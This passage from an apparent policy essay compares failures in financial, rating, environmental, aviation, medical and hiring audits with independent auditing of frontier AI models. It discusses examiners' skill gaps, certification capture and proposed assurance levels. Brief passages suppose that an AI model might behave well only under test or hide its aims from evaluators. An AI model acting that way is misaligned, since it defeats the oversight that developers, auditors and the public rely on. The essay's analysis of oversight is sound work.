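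EY blamed a sophisticated global fraud for the hole in Wirecard's accounts, RTÉ reports. Forged documents can fool a careful auditor, but even a trainee can write to a bank to confirm a balance. EY lacked evidence that it could have obtained without special knowledge of payments technology.

Germany's Auditor Oversight Body (2023) found breaches of professional duty in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors, while seven others avoided a decision by giving up their licences. The body could not legally name the firm, but Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* identifies it as EY. Losing clients such as Commerzbank probably hurt EY more than the fine.

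Investors are still trying to recover money from EY. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled that their joint test case against the firm was inadmissible, and their lawyers plan to resume individual lawsuits, according to *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026). The verdict in the criminal trial over Wirecard is due on 14 January 2027.

### Carillion: estimates that suited the managers

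Carillion, a British construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018. Its accounts depended heavily on forecasts. A builder with a £100 million contract and expected total costs of £90 million can report half of the expected profit, or £5 million, when the work is half finished. But if the final cost will be £110 million, it should report the whole £10 million loss at once. Whether the builder reports a profit or a loss therefore depends on its estimate of the final cost.

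KPMG gave Carillion clean opinions for 2014, 2015 and 2016, the last of them on 1 March 2017. By September Carillion had announced expected losses of £1.045 billion, mostly on its contracts. The regulator, the FRC, found in *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) that KPMG had failed to respond to many signs that Carillion's core business was losing money and that the company relied on unsustainable short-term measures for cash. KPMG had also accepted managers' estimates even where they looked unreasonable or inconsistent with accounting standards.

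KPMG also finished some of its checks more than six weeks after signing the 2016 opinion, and some of its records were misleading. A separate case concerned 2013, when Carillion changed its IT supplier. The new supplier also paid Carillion for some intellectual property and contributed to the cost of leaving the old supplier. Carillion treated these as unrelated deals, which raised its profit significantly. KPMG did not gather enough evidence that this was right. (If a supplier pays a customer £20 million and then charges £20 million more for its services, the customer hasn't really earned anything.)

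In auditing Carillion, KPMG mainly failed to challenge figures that it had the skill to question. The regulator said many of the breaches concerned "the most basic and fundamental audit concepts", such as scepticism and sufficient evidence. It also made four findings of a lack of objectivity, and noted that Carillion was a very important client for KPMG and for key members of the audit team. An expert in construction costs might still have produced better estimates and made the managers' figures harder to accept.

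The two fines came to £21 million after discounts for cooperation. Jon Holt, who runs KPMG in Britain, said the work had been "very bad, over an extended period" (Insurance Journal, *KPMG Hit With Record Fine in UK for ‘Textbook Failure’*, 2023). KPMG also settled a £1.3 billion lawsuit by Carillion's liquidator (Bloomberg Tax, *UK’s FRC Fines KPMG, Two Former Partners Over Carillion Audit*, 2023).

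### Colonial Bank: a facility the auditors did not understand

Colonial Bank in Alabama lent money to mortgage companies for the short period before they sold their mortgages to investors. Its largest such customer was Taylor, Bean & Whitaker (TBW). Under one facility known as AOT, Colonial paid TBW for pools of mortgages that were supposedly about to become securities. From 2002, TBW and several Colonial employees used these arrangements to hide money that TBW had failed to repay. Most of the AOT pools had no mortgages behind them. The fraud had grown to $2.3 billion by the time it came to light in 2009.

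PwC audited Colonial's parent company throughout this period. In December 2017, federal judge Barbara Rothstein found PwC negligent. Deitch and Skibell describe the ruling in *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup*. One PwC auditor admitted that understanding some of the transactions was "above his paygrade". PwC had a college intern evaluate a $589 million asset, and the intern decided that nobody needed to inspect the mortgages. The auditors compared management's reports with one another to see whether the numbers matched, but missed dates that made no sense.

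More skill would have helped more clearly in this case than in the other three. Someone who understood the facility would have known that its value depended on the mortgages and would have asked to see them. PwC even had a general idea of the danger. Its own papers had listed fraud by a mortgage company as the lending division's biggest risk, according to the regulator that sued it (FDIC 2018).

Yet one of the main fraudsters testified that a request for just ten loan files would have exposed the scheme. PwC argued that the fraudsters would have forged the files, and the judge replied that nobody would ever know. In PwC's defense, the bank's staff worked hard to deceive it. Managers in the mortgage department circulated an email with false explanations to give the auditors if they found the problem, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC only the FDIC over Colonial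 fraud*.

In 2018 the judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had covered the bank's depositors. PwC and the FDIC settled for $335 million the next year. PwC could presumably have avoided the problem by giving the work to a colleague who knew mortgage lending, but an assurance firm may have no one with the expertise to assess a frontier model.

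### What inspectors find in ordinary audits

Famous scandals are a poor guide to how often audits go wrong. Inspections are better, because regulators also look at audits of companies that have not collapsed. PCAOB inspectors read parts of the files for selected audits and ask whether the firm had enough evidence when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits that fell short:

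| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These six firms do better than most. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) estimates a rate of 39% for all the firms inspected in 2024, including small ones. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined. The PCAOB picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may be lower.

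Britain grades audits differently, so its figures aren't directly comparable. In the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements. The figure was 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the others. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten a year earlier.

The American improvement is so large that some people doubt it. The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have put it at 17%. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it acknowledges that this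 is speculation. EY attributes its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Both explanations could be partly true, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because the law keeps the draft reports confidential. A lower deficiency rate is evidence of better audits only if the inspectors are as strict as before.

A deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence to support the opinion, though the accounts may still be correct. An inspector might find, for instance, that an auditor accepted a list of unpaid invoices without checking that the customers existed, even if the customers may be real. Firms often go back and do the missing work, which usually confirms the original opinion but sometimes uncovers a serious error.

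The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a company correcting its accounts. The rates in the table imply that about 39 of the 312 were deficient, so most deficiencies seem to do no visible harm. But one in 312 isn't the true rate of wrong accounts, because inspectors read only parts of each file and usually lack the information to say whether the accounts are wrong. Wrong accounts can also go uncorrected for years, as Wirecard's did.

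A large share of the problems found in audits involve estimates. The FRC's most frequent findings concern impairment, which is the writing down of assets that are worth less than their value in the accounts. Of the inspections that covered impairment, 49% produced a finding, most commonly about how well the auditor had challenged the company's assumptions. The rate was 30% for provisions, which are estimates of future costs and losses, and 29% for valuations of investments, property and financial assets. In the US, the testing of estimates was one of the two most common problems at both BDO and Grant Thornton.

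Impairment is hard to audit because small changes in a forecast matter so much. Suppose a company values a subsidiary at £180 million and expects it to produce £10 million of cash next year. A standard formula divides that cash by the required rate of return minus the expected growth rate:

value = next year's cash ÷ (required return − growth)

With a required return of 8% and growth of 2%, the subsidiary is worth £167 million, and the company must write off £13 million. With growth of 3%, it is worth £200 million, and the company writes off nothing. An auditor can check the arithmetic in seconds but has to know the business to judge whether 3% is realistic.

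### Whether inspecting the auditors helps

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US according to whether the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect them. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect all such auditors, but for years China and several European countries refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors who were open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits.

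Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, and more warnings aren't necessarily more accurate warnings. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) dealt with part of this problem in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* by following the same audit firms over time. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of clients' financial controls, the firm gave more adverse opinions on controls, including to clients who deserved them because their accounts turned out to contain errors. Fees also rose, which suggests that the auditors were doing more work.

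Investors also seem to have trusted profit figures more once the auditors had come under inspection. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices then responded more strongly to surprising profit figures.

This is decent evidence that inspection makes auditors work harder and report more bad news, but weaker evidence that it makes them more skilled. PCAOB inspectors know accounting at least as well as the people they inspect, so they can recognise a missing test. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI auditors. Its inspectors could catch a firm that skipped a test it had promised to run, as EY skipped the letter to the bank, but they might not notice that a test was missing if nobody had thought of it.

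### What the public thinks an audit promises

In a standard audit opinion, the auditor states with reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material errors. Many people take this to mean that the company is healthy and honest. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver the *expectation gap*.

Brenda Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) used a survey in New Zealand to study the gap between what the public expects of auditors and what it thinks they deliver. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, such as a guarantee that the accounts are completely accurate. Another 50% came from standards that did not require things the public could reasonably expect, and the remaining 16% came from auditors who seemed to fall short of existing standards.

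PwC's witnesses accepted that they had a duty to design the Colonial Bank audit to detect fraud, and its staff repeatedly admitted that they had not done so. Unreasonable expectations therefore don't explain this failure, although the profession sometimes answers critics as if they explained the whole gap between what people expect of audits and what auditors do.

For AI, weak standards would probably be the largest part of the gap. A clearer report could stop careful readers from mistaking an audit of a company's procedures for an assessment of its model's safety, but auditors would still lack an adequate standard for judging that safety.

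People who misread an audit opinion may also have little legal protection. Deitch and Skibell explain that many American states bar outsiders from suing an auditor for negligence unless they had direct dealings with it. The company usually can't sue over a fraud by its managers, because courts treat the managers' wrongdoing as the company's. The FDIC won its case partly because the judge thought Alabama's courts would treat a public body that takes over a failed bank differently from the bank itself.

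### How far the comparison with AI goes

Financial auditors have several kinds of help that AI auditors mostly lack, including a detailed set of rules. Accounting standards specify, for example, when a builder must report an expected loss, so two auditors can disagree about the forecast but not about whether a forecast loss must be reported. No comparable rule specifies how much sabotage in a test makes a model unsafe to release.

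Double-entry bookkeeping also helps financial auditors, because a company records every transaction in two places. If a shop sells a coat for £100, its sales rise by £100 and so does its cash. A manager who invents the sale must also invent the cash, or a customer who owes it, and an outsider can check whether either exists. The shortfall in Wirecard's accounts appeared as cash, which a bank could deny holding. TBW's missing repayments appeared as mortgages, which somebody could ask to see. If training has left an AI model with a tendency to behave well only in tests, there is no second record that would reveal it.

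Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against records kept by its banks, customers and suppliers, which usually have no reason to lie for it. Auditors could check some claims about AI in the same way. A data centre could confirm how much computing power a developer bought, and a hospital could report how many tumours a system missed. But the developer holds nearly all the records of how it trained and tested a model.

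Managers can deceive auditors, and several at Colonial did so together for years. But they had to keep a secret set of books and email one another, and any of them could have confessed. A model that behaves differently under test doesn't need accomplices who could confess or leave such evidence.

Accounting estimates are the part of accounting most like AI safety claims. The claim that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm is closer to a forecast of what a building will cost than to a bank balance. Auditors have long experience with forecasts, detailed standards to follow and regulators who read their files, yet the FRC still finds problems in about half of the impairment work it inspects. Most financial forecasts can also eventually be checked against what happened. Carillion announced its losses within months of its last clean audit opinion, whereas a rare fault in an AI model might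 stay hidden until the developer had replaced the model.

Supporters of AI auditing can fairly reply that early financial auditing lacked most of these aids too. A British law of 1844 required many companies to appoint auditors but did not require them to have qualifications, and the auditors were often shareholders. In the US, investigators discovered in 1938 that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditor, Price Waterhouse, had not watched anyone count the stock or asked customers to confirm what they supposedly owed, because the profession didn't require either check. The profession made both standard practice the next year.

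The reply is right that auditors can start before they have good standards, and that they can learn from failures what to check. AI auditors can also learn some lessons from financial auditing's scandals without repeating them, as Brundage and colleagues urge. But double-entry bookkeeping was already centuries old in 1844, so the first company auditors had a structure to work with. What they audited also changed slowly. The stock count that auditors adopted in 1939 still works in a warehouse today, while a test that reveals deception in this year's models may not work on next year's.

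## What happens when certifiers depend on those they certify?

*Certification capture* occurs when a certifier serves the companies it certifies rather than the people who rely on its certificates. This usually happens without bribery. An examiner may need a company's fees, make friends among its staff, or rely on its engineers to explain the system. Arthur Andersen had experts who objected to Enron's accounts, but the firm also risked losing a large client. An AI evaluator could instead have secure funding but nobody who understands the system as well as its makers do.

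A certifier may depend on the company it certifies for money or for expertise, and each kind of dependence calls for a different remedy. An inspector who needs a bakery's fee may know that the bread contains gluten and keep quiet. Another inspector may be honest but not understand the bakery's new mixing machine, so they ask the bakery's engineer whether it can contaminate the flour and write down the answer. Paying the second inspector out of public funds wouldn't help, because they would still rely on the engineer.

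As the skill gap widens, the examiner depends more on the company's expertise and has to take more on trust. Suppose an examination involves 40 technical judgements, and each explanation the examiner accepts from the company has an independent 2% chance of hiding a serious error. An examiner who can make 30 of the judgements alone accepts ten explanations, and the chance that at least one hides a serious error is 18%. If the next system is so advanced that the same examiner can make only ten judgements alone, they accept 30 explanations and the chance rises to 45%, even though the examiner and the company are as honest as before.

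### The banks that paid for their ratings

Before 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities, then bundled many of those into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). They sold each CDO in slices. Investors in the top slice got their money first, so they would lose only if a great many borrowers stopped paying. Rating agencies gave most of this debt their best grade, AAA, which traditionally meant a chance of failure below 1%.

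The bank that put together a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) usually chose the rating agency and paid for the rating. If the bank and the agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. Banks also had free access to the agencies' software, so they generally knew the likely rating before they asked for one, and could adjust a deal until it got the rating they wanted.

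Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share the agency did rate AAA. According to their 2009 draft, the actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and about 12 percentage points larger on average. The agency was most generous to the CDOs that did worst in its model. In the bottom fifth, the model would have rated 42.6% of the CDO AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. On a $1 billion CDO, the difference is an extra $268 million of supposedly very safe debt.

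Sensible reasons, such as insurance or an experienced manager, didn't explain these adjustments. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its own standards for default risk, the AAA slices would have been rated BBB on average, several grades lower.

Lack of skill played some part in this, since the models underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. But the agency's model was more accurate than its published ratings, so the agency had, and ignored, better information than it gave investors.

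Getting a second rating didn't help much either. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about a CDO's risks, yet typically arrived at AAA slices of the same size. The paper attributes adjustments at both agencies to competitive pressure.

A two-year Senate subcommittee investigation found that managers at credit rating agencies had threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative business, according to Truthout's *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody's, S&P*. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that the agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, then started mass downgrades in July 2007. The subcommittee's staff thought these downgrades were perhaps "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".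 The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, records that the agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities to junk, including over 90% of those on subprime securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

### Paying pollution auditors differently

Ratings from before 2008 can't show what the same agencies would have done if somebody else had paid them. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to showing how such a change affects auditors. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work and their pay.

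Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator. Every audit team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports.

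But the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half of them, chosen at random, got a new system with four changes:

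- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, in the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew these *back-checks* could happen but not when.
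- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

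| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors were still inventing some readings, as the 39% in the table shows.

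Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at factories under the new one, so the improvement can't be due to better auditors. These firms already knew how to measure smoke, and they did it more honestly when the factory no longer chose and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues also measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The fall was mostly in water pollution and mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

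The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, since every factory in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, because the pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if factories could still pick their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with a central pool.

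Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a college could measure the same chimney with its own instrument. The same scheme would suit an AI certificate whose claims a second examiner can measure, such as how many cancers a scan reader missed. It would be much less useful for checking the claim that a model has no hidden aims. If both examiners would miss the fault, their findings would match and the first examiner would still receive the bonus.

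### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's eyes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in this programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Some of the Boeing employees were "authorised representatives", engineers paid by Boeing who judged on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met FAA rules.

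The FAA had good reasons to delegate certification work to Boeing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone else, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The system also seemed to work. In the nine years before the first MAX crash, accidents on US passenger airlines killed one passenger.

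The fault in the MAX was in software called MCAS. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS pushed it back down by moving part of the tail. In Boeing's early design, it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor was wrong, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

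Key people at the FAA didn't know how powerful MCAS had become. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. FAA engineers could surely have understood the danger of relying on a single sensor, but the agency had handed over so much of the detailed work that they depended on Boeing to tell them where to look.

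A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of the test, and none of them reported it to the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

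In this case, financial dependence and dependence on expertise reinforced each other. The FAA lacked the staff to follow the details, so it relied on people who did, and their careers depended on Boeing. Hiring more independent FAA engineers would have helped with both problems. It may be hard to find enough people who can follow the details of a frontier AI model and have never worked for a developer.

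### The silicone that nobody tested

A certifier sometimes depends on the company it certifies for evidence that takes little expertise to check. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to around 300,000 women in about 65 countries. EU law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For about a decade, PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use.

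TÜV Rheinland visited the factory of PIP, a French breast implant maker, eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone beforehand and presented records describing the approved gel. The certifier checked the company's documents and procedures, but did not test an implant or look at PIP's purchases. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and PIP's founder went to prison.

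A laboratory could have told the two silicones apart. Even an auditor who knew no chemistry could have compared the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. Making 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel each would require 30 tonnes, so an auditor who found invoices for only five tonnes would have reason to ask why.

TÜV Rheinland says that it followed the rules and that PIP deceived it. The EU's highest court partly supported this in 2017, ruling that notified bodies did not have to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records unless they had signs that something was wrong. But a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

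Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep its fee, and its auditors presumably understood quality systems. They certified that the paperwork described a safe implant, but PIP sold different implants. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by reading safety test results without confirming that the company tested the model its customers use.

### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

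This is simple arithmetic, so auditors don't need to match the tool's skill. But the employer hires the auditor and largely decides whether the law applies to its own tool. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor. Two employers could use the same software and reach opposite conclusions about whether they need an audit.

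For the first compliance study, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover it, or might have kept its audit private because it disliked the results. The maximum fine is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more.

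Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse ratios had good reason not to publish. If 100 employers commission honest audits, 60 get good results, and only those 60 publish, readers will see only good results even though no auditor was lenient.

The published audits also have gaps. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, which covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose that, in the example above, another 60 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 18 of them. If it selected 15 of 30 men and 3 of 30 women in this group, the true impact ratio is about 0.66, not 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues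 found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

Auditors may be unable to fill these gaps. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's system and training data. Even an auditor independent of both may therefore have to rely on the figures they provide.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If all of those were real, the department's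 detection rate was at most about 6%.

The department could have done better reviews with the help it already had, but it hadn't used its own workbook for them or consulted the city's technology office. The law relies on complaints, yet 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. Nothing in DLA Piper's account suggests that employers had won the department over, so capture is probably the wrong explanation for its poor reviews. But employers who choose their own auditors have less reason to pick a careful one if the city rarely notices a bad audit.

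### SOC 2 reports from a template

Software vendors now collect much of the evidence for SOC 2 reports automatically, and some also find the accountant who signs the reports. This gives those vendors a new power over the accountant, because they can send or withhold hundreds of clients.

*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026 in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy, describes the results. It reports that some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and that their marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a firm can be "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". A follow-up article in April, *SOC Engagements*, told accountants to look closely at contracts that make them financially dependent on a vendor or give the vendor control over their judgement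 or access to evidence.

The critics compete with these cheaper firms, and the vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. Collecting evidence automatically may well be better than taking dozens of screenshots. Still, two companies with different systems and risks shouldn't need identical tests.

The AICPA evidently agrees. Accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect their files. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, from May 2026, explains that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. It warns that reading one file is often not enough, so reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five engagements from different partners. Starting 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact review leaders early and help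 them choose which engagements to inspect.

A reviewer who knows almost nothing about cybersecurity can notice that five reports are the same. Comparing reports exposes accountants who haven't tried, but it won't reveal whether a report tailored to one client is any good.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies also choose their examiners. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, so Accenture could lose a valuable contract. METR and Transluce are in a better position. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. But companies still have to invite them. A company that resents METR's findings has no fee to cut, though it could decline to renew METR's access, and METR could then publish little about the company's internal models. METR has independent funding, as auditors did in Gujarat, but it isn't randomly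 assigned to the companies it evaluates.

Auditors who work inside a company also form personal ties with its staff. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk and enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays. He said they then find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, the law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

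Banking, which Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators, gives this worry some support. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its bank supervision. Beim's 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks they worked in, and quoted one employee who said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These supervisors had public salaries and legal powers, neither of which METR's team at Anthropic has.

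Some ties between evaluators and AI companies exist before an evaluation begins. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. A former Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

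AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, but they also make independent examiners hard to find. As the skill gap widens, fewer people will be able to examine the strongest models, and a larger share of those people will have former colleagues, friends or spouses at the companies that build them. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the examiners more independent but probably less able to find faults.

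Chiodo's own advice to give auditors access to people above all runs into the same difficulty. Auditors come to like engineers and share their view of the model by talking with them. An auditor who kept away from the staff would avoid this but understand much less.

Defenders of embedded evaluation can point out that evaluators are allowed to publish unfavourable findings, and that Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI has withheld something. These safeguards make it harder for a company to suppress a bad result, but they don't help if a friendly evaluator never pursues the result, or accepts a mistaken explanation and publishes it in good faith.

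Disclosing fees helps readers judge the evaluator's motives, especially if the evaluator also says what share of its income comes from each company. A firm that gets 2% of its revenue from Anthropic can afford to lose the contract, while one that gets 60% may not survive the loss. But disclosure alone seems a weak protection. Investors bought AAA-rated securities even though they could easily learn that the banks selling them had paid for the ratings.

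The argument that reputation keeps certifiers honest is stronger for specialists than for large firms. METR does little except evaluate AI, so it would have trouble recovering if it cleared a model that then caused a disaster. But the credit rating agencies also had reputations to protect, and they found that a lenient rating earned a fee immediately, while any embarrassment came years later. An AI certifier might be embarrassed even later, or never, if the developer replaces a faulty model before anyone discovers the fault.

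The best defence of invited examiners is that outsiders have so far got inside frontier companies only by consent. If critics reject every examiner a company has invited, there will be none inside, and METR's six people at Anthropic have surely learned things that nobody outside would otherwise know. But a company that can refuse entry can also favour examiners it expects to be gentle, without asking them for a good report. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts to be open are good but "only based on their goodwill". Companies are most likely to lose that goodwill when an evaluator finds something serious.

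## Which changes to audits could make up for a gap in skill?

Most proposals for better AI audits would give examiners more access to a company or more independence from it. Both are worth having, but neither gives examiners the skill to recognise a fault in a system that outperforms them. It is therefore useful to ask which failure each proposal would fix.

### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal is the scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. Some of them work at METR, Apollo, Transluce and AIUC, which could gain business from the proposal, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss. Roughly, auditors take less on the company's word at each higher level.

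| Level | Time and access | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; remote tests of one system and a few internal documents | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' workings, internal records and staff in several departments | Also cooling-off periods, several sources of income and published terms | $1 million or more |
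| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to every model, record and relevant employee | Stricter again, and somebody other than the company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also checks of hardware and short-notice inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer promises that a committee will approve every model before employees can use it, but a manager quietly skips this step for one research model. An AAL-1 audit would almost certainly miss this, because the auditors examine a different system and mostly believe what the company tells them. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not those that take skill to bring out. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of remote testing produced no evidence that the system could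 reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

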